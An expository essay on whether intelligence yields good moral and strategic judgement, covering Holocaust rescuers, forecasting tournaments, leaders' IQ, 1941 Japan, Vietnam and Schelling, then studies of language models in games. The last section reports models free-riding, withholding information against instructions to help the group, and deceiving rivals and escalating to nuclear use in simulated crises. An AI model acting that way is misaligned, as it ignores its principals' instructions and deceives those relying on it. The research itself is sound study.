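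Schacht's acquittal also shows why a high average score at Nuremberg is weak evidence of a link between intelligence and wickedness. The three defendants the court acquitted averaged 136, compared with 126 for the eleven it sentenced to hang. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and a clever man may be better at defending himself or keeping his name off documents. The tests are good evidence against the idea that only stupid people could have done such things, but they can't show that clever people were more likely to do them, because anyone who rises to the top of a modern government has probably won many competitions that favour intelligence.

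### Who rescued Jews?

Only about 0.5% of people under Nazi occupation actively helped rescue Jews. If education tends to produce moral courage, the rescuers should have been better educated than their neighbours.

The best-known study of rescuers can't show whether education made people more likely to help. Samuel Oliner survived the war as a boy because a Polish peasant woman took him in. To find out why people like her had helped, he and his wife Pearl later interviewed 406 rescuers and 126 people who had not been rescuers. Westhues (1996), in *Review of Samuel P. Oliner and Pearl M Oliner, The Altruistic Personality*, explains that they matched the second group to the first in age, sex, education and location. This was a sensible way to study personality, but it removed any difference in education between the groups.

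The Oliners found that rescuers had more often grown up with friends of other religions and classes than bystanders had. The rescuers' parents had been more likely to reason with them than to hit them, and had taught them to care for others. Bystanders more often remembered lessons in obedience. The Oliners called the resulting trait "extensivity", a tendency to feel responsible for people outside one's own circle. They doubted that teaching independence of mind would protect people from tyranny, and thought it more important to give children caring relationships with many kinds of people.

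*Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley, 2005) compared the education of 80 rescuers, 73 bystanders who had mostly lived on the same streets, and 43 people who had left Europe before the war. All had since moved to North America. The three groups didn't differ significantly in education, but the test was weak and could easily have missed a moderate difference. It seems to have divided fewer than 200 people among 22 levels of education, or about three people from each group per level. It also used their education after the war, when some may have gone back to school.

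Moral reasoning distinguished the groups much better. Participants discussed four situations in which the main character's needs conflicted with someone else's, and scored points for appealing to principles they had made their own. Rescuers averaged 10.8, compared with 4.1 for bystanders and 4.3 for the emigrants. Of seven traits, including empathy and willingness to take risks, moral reasoning was the best at separating rescuers from the others. This result is among the strongest evidence that people who reason better about morality also behave better.

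But the interviews took place in 1991. Someone who risked her life to hide a family had almost 50 years to think about why, which may have changed how she reasoned. The interviewers didn't mention the war until after the personality tests, but this couldn't remove its effect on the rescuers. The measure also gives higher scores to people who put others' welfare first, so it partly reflects what they care about, not only how well they think.

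Caring may have made people more likely to rescue Jews because it stopped them from weighing the risks. Kroneberg, Yaish and Stocké (2010), in *Norms and Rationality in Electoral Participation and in the Rescue of Jews*, found that people with strong feelings of social responsibility disregarded the risks of helping. Those risks were a strong reason to refuse. In occupied Poland, for example, the penalty for hiding a Jew was death, often for the helper's family as well.

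Whether people rescued Jews also depended on circumstances. In *Altruism*, Varese and Yaish reanalysed data on rescuers and others, and point out that a willing person might not know how to help, or might fear that the stranger at the door was an informer. A direct request solved the first problem, and the second was easier if the rescuer already knew the person or a trusted friend had sent them. The published version, *The importance of being asked* (2000), reports that being asked made people much more likely to help, and that few of those asked refused. The low refusal rate can't be generalised to everyone, because Jews could be killed if they asked the wrong person and so presumably avoided people who seemed hostile. Still, perhaps some bystanders would have helped if anyone had asked them.

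*Rescuers, Holocaust*, an encyclopedia article, says that rescuers varied greatly in education, politics and religion, and that none of these predicted who would help. It found that they tended to be individualists who didn't quite fit into their communities. Braun, in *Protectors of Pluralism*, puts more weight on the community. He argues that a church's position in its surroundings mattered, rather than anything inherent in its members or beliefs. Churches in the local minority, whether Catholic or Protestant, were more likely to protect Jews. Their members knew what it was like to be outnumbered, and they already had close networks that outsiders found hard to penetrate.

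Death rates also varied greatly between countries. About 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians still argue about the reasons, which include how the Germans ran each country and how easy it was to escape. Humanity in Action reports that some historians now think even a single country is too varied to explain as a whole. But nobody attributes the lower death rate in France to the French being better educated than the Dutch.

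## Strategic judgement among gifted experts and leaders

Governments employ clever, well-informed people to predict what other countries will do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing how well such people predict, asking 284 experts to estimate the chances of political and economic events. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as slow, moderate or fast economic growth, and the experts divided ten points among them. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* counts more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three estimates separately.

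The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, and sometimes did little better than chance. They beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short summaries, but specialists were no more accurate on their own subjects than experts from other fields.

How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. This exaggerates the typical gap because it compares the best foxes with the worst hedgehogs. But hedgehogs also did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because knowing more helped them defend a favourite theory.

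### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock and his colleagues later tested intelligence directly. From 2011, a research agency serving the American intelligence services ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years.

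The Brier score measures forecasting accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. If you give an event a 75% chance and it occurs, you score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, while someone who treated every outcome as equally likely would have scored 0.53.

These are the correlations with accuracy, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one:

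| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Revising forecasts often** | 0.49 |
| **Working in a team** | 0.30 |
| **Time spent on each question** | 0.30 |
| **Intelligence** | 0.22 |
| **Political knowledge** | 0.22 |
| **Training in probability** | 0.17 |
| **Open-minded thinking** | 0.10 |

More intelligent forecasters were more accurate, although intelligence alone accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The link would probably be stronger in the general population, because the forecasters all had degrees and did almost as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

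The researchers assigned teams and training at random, so these probably caused the improvement in accuracy. The link between frequent revision and accuracy is harder to interpret, because later forecasts can use newer information. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, that link disappeared, but the link between intelligence and accuracy remained.

Practice may partly make up for lower intelligence. Over the first 50 questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with scores on a Raven test, the pattern puzzle used in the Warwick experiments. Over the last 50, the correlation was only 0.10.

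The forecasting tournament made learning easier than government does. Its questions had clear answers, usually within months, and forecasters saw their scores. They also had no part in the events they predicted. A leader considering war has to predict how an enemy will respond to their own choice, and may get only one chance to learn from the result.

### Are intelligent leaders better leaders?

In *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of people studied. The link was stronger when researchers relied on other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than when they used written tests. Some observers may have assumed that successful leaders were intelligent.

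Too much intelligence might even make a leader less persuasive. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model in which people can follow a leader's reasoning only if the leader is no more than one standard deviation above them, while those more intelligent than the leader are potential critics. If the leader is *x* standard deviations above the group's average, support is

(share of the group between *x* − 1 and *x*) − (share above *x*).

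If scores follow a bell curve, this is greatest when *x* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. The ideal leader therefore scores about 18 IQ points above the group's average.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested the question in their title, *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, on middle managers, mostly in multinational companies. They expected ratings from subordinates, colleagues and bosses to peak at an IQ of about 124. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell. But only 171 of the 379 managers had complete data, and the managers took a 12-minute intelligence test in English, although most worked in countries where English isn't the main language. The ratings also measure how people saw these managers, not whether their decisions were good.

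Simonton (2006), in *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership*, found no such peak among American presidents. He estimated the IQs of 42 presidents and compared them with historians' ratings of their greatness. The correlations were between 0.31 and 0.35 for most versions of the estimates. A broader measure called "intellectual brilliance" had a correlation of 0.56.

These estimates are very rough. In the 1920s, a psychologist estimated IQs for eight of the presidents from biographical accounts of their early lives. Simonton estimated the other 34 statistically from two personality ratings. His four estimates for George W. Bush range from 111 to 138.5. Raters scored brilliance from descriptions with the names removed, so they didn't know whom they were judging. But the biographers did, and a biographer who admires a president's achievements may describe him as more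 insightful. The brilliance measure also includes being "wise", which comes close to assuming good judgement.

Being rated a great president isn't the same as having good judgement either. In *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, Simonton (2018) describes an equation that explains 82% of the variation in presidents' greatness ratings using brilliance, years in office, years at war, scandals, assassination and being a war hero. More years at war go with a higher rating, so a president who skilfully avoids a war may get little credit for it. Ratings of character and integrity didn't closely match ratings of greatness.

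### Von Neumann and preventive war

Few people have understood the theory of strategy as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He proved one of game theory's first major theorems in 1928, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the book that established the subject. After the Second World War he advised the American government on nuclear weapons, and reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build many of its own.

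The best-known evidence is a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, in which the journalist Clay Blair wrote that von Neumann was saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation is second-hand and may have been partly bravado. Von Neumann was more careful in a 1951 letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, in which he said he thought a total war with the Soviet Union very probable and concluded that the United States should arm as fast as it could.

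Von Neumann's reasoning deserves to be taken seriously. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five, and everyone knew that this advantage would shrink. This is the problem of preventive war that Fearon describes. If a war now would kill 10 million people and a later one 100 million, attacking now would save lives on average whenever the chance of the later war was above 10%, provided the attack removed the danger for good. Von Neumann therefore didn't need to be certain that war was coming. The fact that it never came doesn't prove him wrong either, because it came close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

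But an attack probably wouldn't have removed the danger. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people without forcing the Soviet Union to surrender or stopping its army from overrunning Western Europe. If the danger had a 50% chance of returning after the attack, the threshold in the example would double to 20%.

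Von Neumann also seems to have been too sure about Soviet intentions. Blair quotes him as saying, "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when." This prediction left out the possibility that two nuclear powers would deter each other for decades. He told a Senate committee in 1955 that his hostility to communism came largely from living under it for a few months in Hungary in 1919. Game theory could help him choose a strategy only after he had estimated the chance of war by other means.

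Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in a major 1950 policy paper. They doubted it would force a surrender and thought many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

### Japan's decision in 1941

Japan's leaders had good estimates of American strength before they attacked the United States. In the summer of 1941, a government institute had more than 30 promising young officials and officers simulate a war between the two countries. They concluded that Japan would lose and told the cabinet so in August. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, reportedly answered that it was only a desk exercise, and that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 either. The same month, Colonel Hideo Iwakuro returned from Washington and reported that the United States produced 20 times as much steel as Japan and had about ten times its overall capacity for war. The army soon sent him to command a regiment.

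But Japan was running out of oil. It bought about 80% of its supply from the United States, which cut off sales that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan had less than two years' supply left, so its navy would grow weaker every month. The United States wanted Japan to leave China as well as Indochina. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to protect the operation.

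Japan's leaders adopted a plan in November for how the war would end. It assumed that Japan would capture the resources it needed, Germany would help to defeat Britain, and the United States would lose the will to fight. Japan could not invade the United States or destroy its factories, so the plan depended on what Americans would choose to do. Japan's leaders badly misjudged that choice. After Pearl Harbor, only one member of Congress voted against war, and a compromise peace became almost impossible.

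The economic historian Kuniaki Makino thinks the bleak estimates may even have encouraged Japan's leaders to go to war. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often take large risks to avoid a certain loss. In their study, 92% of people chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. Japan's leaders saw a similar choice between certain decline and a war they would probably lose.

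The war in China had also already killed more than 150,000 Japanese soldiers, and Tojo argued that withdrawing would waste their sacrifice. This is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already put into it, even though stopping would lead to a better outcome.

The leaders' jobs made it hard for them to be honest. Several admirals privately doubted that Japan could win a long war. But the navy had justified its budget for decades by preparing to fight the United States, and admitting that it couldn't win would have given the army a reason to take the navy's money and steel. In October 1941 the navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, left the choice between war and peace to the prime minister instead of saying plainly that the navy couldn't win.

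### Escalation in Vietnam

The officials who took the United States into a major war in Vietnam had remarkable academic records. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had taught at Harvard Business School and run the Ford Motor Company. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, became a Harvard dean at 34. The journalist David Halberstam called his 1972 book about them *The Best and the Brightest*.

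They too had plenty of warning. In 1964 Bundy took part in Pentagon war games in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson in July 1965 that heavy American casualties would begin a "well-nigh irreversible process", because the country couldn't then stop without humiliation.

Bundy himself wasn't confident. His February 1965 memo recommending sustained bombing put the chance of success between 25% and 75%. He argued that the policy would be worth it even if it failed, partly because it would show that the United States had tried. Bombing began in March, and Johnson sent large numbers of ground troops that summer. In November, McNamara warned him that sending more troops would still leave a 50% chance of stalemate by early 1967, at a higher level of violence, but recommended sending them anyway. By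 1969 there were more than 540,000 American troops in Vietnam. Over 58,000 Americans and at least a million Vietnamese died in the war, which North Vietnam won in 1975.

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that the presidents and most of their advisers understood their chances. They thought losing South Vietnam would be a disaster, abroad and at home, so at each stage they did just enough to avoid losing it. On this view, their forecasts were fairly good, and their mistake was to treat defeat as so disastrous that almost any alternative looked better. Ball had challenged that assumption, arguing that allies would worry more about American judgement than about American resolve. As more soldiers died, withdrawing also meant admitting that they had died for nothing.

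The ground strategy had a simpler flaw. American commanders hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, and counted bodies to measure their progress. Analysts in McNamara's own department later found that the enemy started most of the fighting. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less while it waited. The body count also couldn't measure how many deaths North Vietnam's leaders would accept to unite the country, which mattered more than anything the Americans counted.

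### Schelling and arms control

The economist Thomas Schelling used similar ideas about threats and incentives to make nuclear war less likely. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described how two countries that both want peace might still attack. Each may fear that the other is about to strike, and each knows that the other has the same fear. If striking first offers a big advantage, that fear alone can start a war.

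So the number of weapons matters less than whether they would survive an attack. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all 100 leaves its enemy with about 20 and itself with none. If each carries ten, a country can fire just 20 missiles, aim two warheads at every enemy missile, and leave the enemy with about four while keeping 80. Reducing both sides to ten such missiles would leave the same temptation to strike first. But if both hide their missiles in submarines that nobody can find, striking first achieves very little.

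This led Schelling to conclude that missile defences could be dangerous, which many people found strange. A country that expected to block a weakened counterattack would have more reason to strike first. He and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that countries could cooperate to reduce such dangers even while they remained enemies.

Some policies followed this advice. Schelling led a government committee on accidental war that supported a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the "hotline" in 1963. Others had proposed it too, and the delays in exchanging messages during the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to persuade the two governments. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. Schelling later considered the treaty the high point of arms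 control.

His influence is hard to separate from other causes, since missile defences were also expensive and didn't work very well. The Soviet leaders resisted the argument at first. When McNamara explained the case against defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. The argument could help only once both sides accepted it, and they accepted only part of it. The 1972 agreements limited the number of missile launchers but not of warheads on each missile, so both countries went on to deploy thousands more warheads.

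Schelling's ideas were less useful in Vietnam. According to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's at the Pentagon, asked him how bombing could change North Vietnam's behaviour. They struggled to think of any activity that the North could stop, that the Americans could see had stopped, and that the North couldn't simply resume once the bombing ended. Schelling thought that if bombing hadn't worked within about three weeks, it never would, but the campaign lasted more than three years.

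Nuclear deterrence fit his theory better because both governments badly wanted to survive and each could see most of the other's weapons. In Vietnam, the Americans were trying to influence people whose priorities they didn't understand.

### Why good estimates didn't prevent disaster

Von Neumann, Japan's leaders and Johnson's advisers all knew more about their opponents' weapons and factories than about their motives. Resolve is harder to measure than material strength, and a bluffing enemy has good reason to hide how much it will endure. Intelligence helps people work out the consequences of their assumptions, but they may need another source of evidence to discover that an assumption about someone else's motives is wrong.

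In Tokyo and Washington, accurate estimates also reached people who had reasons to disregard them. The tournament's teams did better than people working alone, but the organisers had trained them to criticise one another. Nobody in the tournament lost a career or a budget by changing a forecast, whereas Oikawa would have risked his navy's budget and honour.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often brilliant people make terrible strategic decisions, because writers tend to remember the cases that went wrong. If gifted leaders caused a disaster in 5% of crises and other leaders in 10%, writers would still have plenty of failures by gifted leaders to describe. A fair comparison would need to include crises that ended quietly and less gifted leaders who faced similar choices.

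McNamara, Bundy and Ball had advised President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, less than three years before the escalation in Vietnam. Many of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles, but they had several days to argue in secret before he had to act. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and later secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy and his advisers also had some luck, because they didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

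## Language models in strategic games

Researchers can give the same game to a weak language model and a strong one to see what difference intelligence makes, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with less gifted advisers. They can also keep the same model and change the game, the partner or how long the model reasons before answering, or they can retrain the model and test it again.

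In commercial models, ability and training usually change together, so a difference between a company's old model and its new one could come from either.

### Similar skill, different conduct

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, in 51,906 trials. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. Affonso used neutral letters in the prompt instead of words like "cooperate", and told the models that the game would last ten rounds.

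The models had similar strategic skills. In games that reward coordination, such as the stag hunt, their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. In games that reward thinking several steps ahead, such as guessing two-thirds of the average, they ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was only 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for thinking ahead.

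It was about 0.5 for cooperation. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. These rates combine ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several in which players share a resource or a bill.

Newer models are generally more capable, but cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's:

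| | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Mini** | GPT-4o: 50.3% | GPT-4.1: 38.5% | GPT-5: 6.3% |
| **OpenAI, Nano** | – | GPT-4.1: 15.1% | GPT-5: 1.5% |
| **Google, Flash** | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |

The two companies' models diverged in how often they cooperated, so greater ability doesn't always push cooperation in the same direction. Their larger models didn't follow a steady trend either. GPT-5.4 cooperated more often than GPT-5.3 (48% versus 23%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less often than Gemini 3 Pro (36% versus 56%).

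Affonso concludes that the company that developed a model is a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. This conclusion rests on comparing averages, because there were too few models per developer for a proper statistical test. The pattern is clearest for Anthropic, whose four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. The developer is a much weaker predictor for OpenAI, whose eight models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

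The way researchers question models may also affect the results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked four recent models from three developers to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. The strategies leaned towards cooperation in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Models may plan more cooperatively than they play, or these four may have been more cooperative than many of Affonso's.

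### Do larger models cooperate more?

Within some model families, larger models cooperate more. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than twice as often as the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini cooperated more than GPT-5 Nano, though both rarely did. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger models about 70%. Affonso suggests that larger models may have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms they absorbed from human writing.

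The real gap between Anthropic's models is probably smaller than the measured one, because the models faced different opponents. The small models played one another as well as simple programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The most advanced models played only the programmed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. For the standard Haiku model, the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If both models had kept the same response rates but met partners who cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds and Haiku in about 37%. The gap would have been 12 percentage points instead of 32. This adjustment may go too far, since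 some of Opus's partners probably cooperated more because Opus did.

The four OpenAI Mini and Nano models all played under the same rules, so comparisons between them don't have this problem. These comparisons are the better evidence that, within a generation, a more capable model may cooperate more.

### Reasoning models as free-riders

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. If better reasoning leads to better cooperation, these models should cooperate better than other language models.

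*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game. Seven copies of the same model each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group. If all seven played in one group, a player got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token they contributed, so each did better by contributing nothing, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

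Before each of the 15 rounds, the players also chose between two groups. In one, they could spend one of their own tokens to take three tokens from another player or to give another player one token, which gave the models a way to enforce cooperation. The other group had no rewards or punishments.

Free-riders here are players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| | Average contribution | Free-riding |
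|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o1-mini (reasoning)** | 5.4 | 69% |
| **o1-preview (reasoning)** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% |

In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct for an individual player. But the other players were copies of o1-mini and often reasoned the same way. They ended each round with an average of 39.8 tokens, slightly less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Copies of GPT-4o averaged 48.1.

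This resembles the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where good reasoning leads players to a bad result. But the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the free-riding, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and their training differed from the other models' in many ways. The three reasoning settings of o3-mini are a better comparison because they use the same model. More reasoning raised its average contribution, but at the highest setting it also free-rode more often. Because of the cost, the researchers ran that setting and o1-preview only once each.

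Newer reasoning models appear to do better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), by de Melo, Feng and colleagues, compared three older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer ones that had it (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against a programmed partner, after reading that the partner was cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner played either generously, forgiving some defections, or extortionately, cooperating just often enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating. The partner also had a face that showed emotions such as joy and regret.

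The newer models were no less cooperative than the older ones, cooperating 52% to 57% of the time overall. They were also good at choosing when to cooperate, doing so 91% of the time with generous partners but only 18% with extortionate ones. A partner's good reputation also made them more likely to cooperate, but less so than good behaviour did. The partner's expression had much less effect on the newer models overall.

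De Melo and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the payoffs, using the "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. Some tried to match a partner's defection even though this earned them fewer points. The newer models cooperated every time.

So the newer models were better at telling a dilemma from a game with an obvious answer. Extended reasoning may have helped, but the newer models also had different training. When the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning, the newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game.

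### The last round

A player who cooperates for nine rounds may be kind or may be planning to defect in the tenth. In Affonso's games, the models knew that the tenth round was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to 1.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed, from 56% to 57%.

This might mean that Claude cooperates on principle, since its written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But Affonso accepts that Claude may not have applied backward induction. A player needs only the first step of that argument here, noticing that nothing comes after round ten. An agent that cooperates because it missed this might stop once it became more capable.

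De Melo and colleagues found a similar split among newer models when the partner was generous. In the last round, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not always if it had a bad one. Claude had understood the harmony game and usually defected in the last round against extortionate partners, so it wasn't cooperating blindly and is less likely to have simply misunderstood the payoffs. These results still can't show that Claude has a principle in any deep sense, because training that rewarded returning favours could produce the same choices.

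For some other models, an oversight seems more likely. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner but only 28.5% when the researchers shuffled the partners. A version of Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. It may have been treating strangers well, or it may have failed to account for the change in partners' ability to reciprocate. Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners (50%) than with the same partner (28%), which is hard to explain as either good strategy or principle.

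Gemini 3 Pro behaves very differently in the tenth round than in the ninth, but in real dealings the parties may not know which meeting is their last. An observer who saw only the earlier rounds could easily mistake a strategic cooperator for a principled one.

### When more memory hurts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that longer memory often made language models less cooperative, even though it should help a player recognise a trustworthy partner. They had copies of seven models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, for up to 500 rounds. The models knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. In theory, patient players like these have a strong reason to cooperate.

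The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see. With no history, the models often defected. Seeing two rounds usually increased cooperation, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, the models cooperated at least 95% of the time however much they could see.

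When the prompt includes a long history of the game, a defection and the retaliation that follows stay in it for many rounds, where they may provoke more defection. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so both the content and the length of the history had affected it.

Cooperation generally fell more slowly as the game history grew when the researchers stopped the models from writing out their reasoning. A model can use its reasoning to plan a lasting partnership or to find more reasons for distrust in the game history.

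Liu and colleagues then retrained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. The examples all came from the public goods game, but with 80 rounds of history, the retrained model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. This is good evidence that training can change how a model behaves towards others without making it more capable in general. It's weaker evidence that reasoning about long-term benefits caused the increase, because 98% of the examples also ended in cooperation, and the model may have learned to cooperate from those endings.

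### Failing to help for free

In all these dilemmas, a model can earn more points by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that incentive. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required four pieces of information, which other copies often held. Asking for information and sending it were free, and the sender kept what it sent. The researchers told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue.

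A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by asking for everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% and OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, although the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between general ability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of ability.

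To find out whether the models were unwilling or incompetent, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 and o3-mini reached more than 90% of the maximum, which shows that they could ask for information and finish the tasks. When a program made the requests and the models only had to answer them, o3 reached 15% and o3-mini 17%. The researchers conclude that both models withheld information, and the models' written reasoning included explicit decisions not to share.

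That explanation fits o3-mini less well, because it had answered about 95% of requests in ordinary play. The automatic program asked every holder for every missing piece, so o3-mini may have handled so many requests badly. Both models did badly when they only had to share, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that o3 did worse because greater capability made it more selfish. A small bonus for sharing improved results, which suggests that some models gave more weight to their own scores than to the instruction to help the group.

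### Simulated nuclear crises

Games with two options can't test how models handle threats, bluffs and compromise. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.

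The models showed a good deal of strategic understanding. They described one another's habits quite accurately and used deception. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, Claude usually went further than it had said it would.

They were much worse at keeping the peace. Claude reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

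The available actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model used any of them, even when it was losing. This is some evidence against the hope that intelligent agents will seek a settlement because fighting harms both sides. But every game ended with a winner, and a model that treats a crisis as a contest has less reason to settle than a government with citizens to protect.

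GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate was 0% without a deadline and 75% with one. Its rivals had come to predict restraint, and some kept predicting it until the final turn. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, and then predicted another threat. As in Tokyo and Washington, recognising a danger didn't ensure a good decision. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

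### What a model takes the game to be

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model's training data probably contains many examples of it. A model may therefore reproduce the standard answer without being able to work it out. Replacing the options' names with neutral letters still leaves the familiar payoffs in place. The harmony game is a useful check because it looks like the dilemma but has a different solution, though it is very easy. De Melo and colleagues recommend harder tests, such as games with several equilibria.

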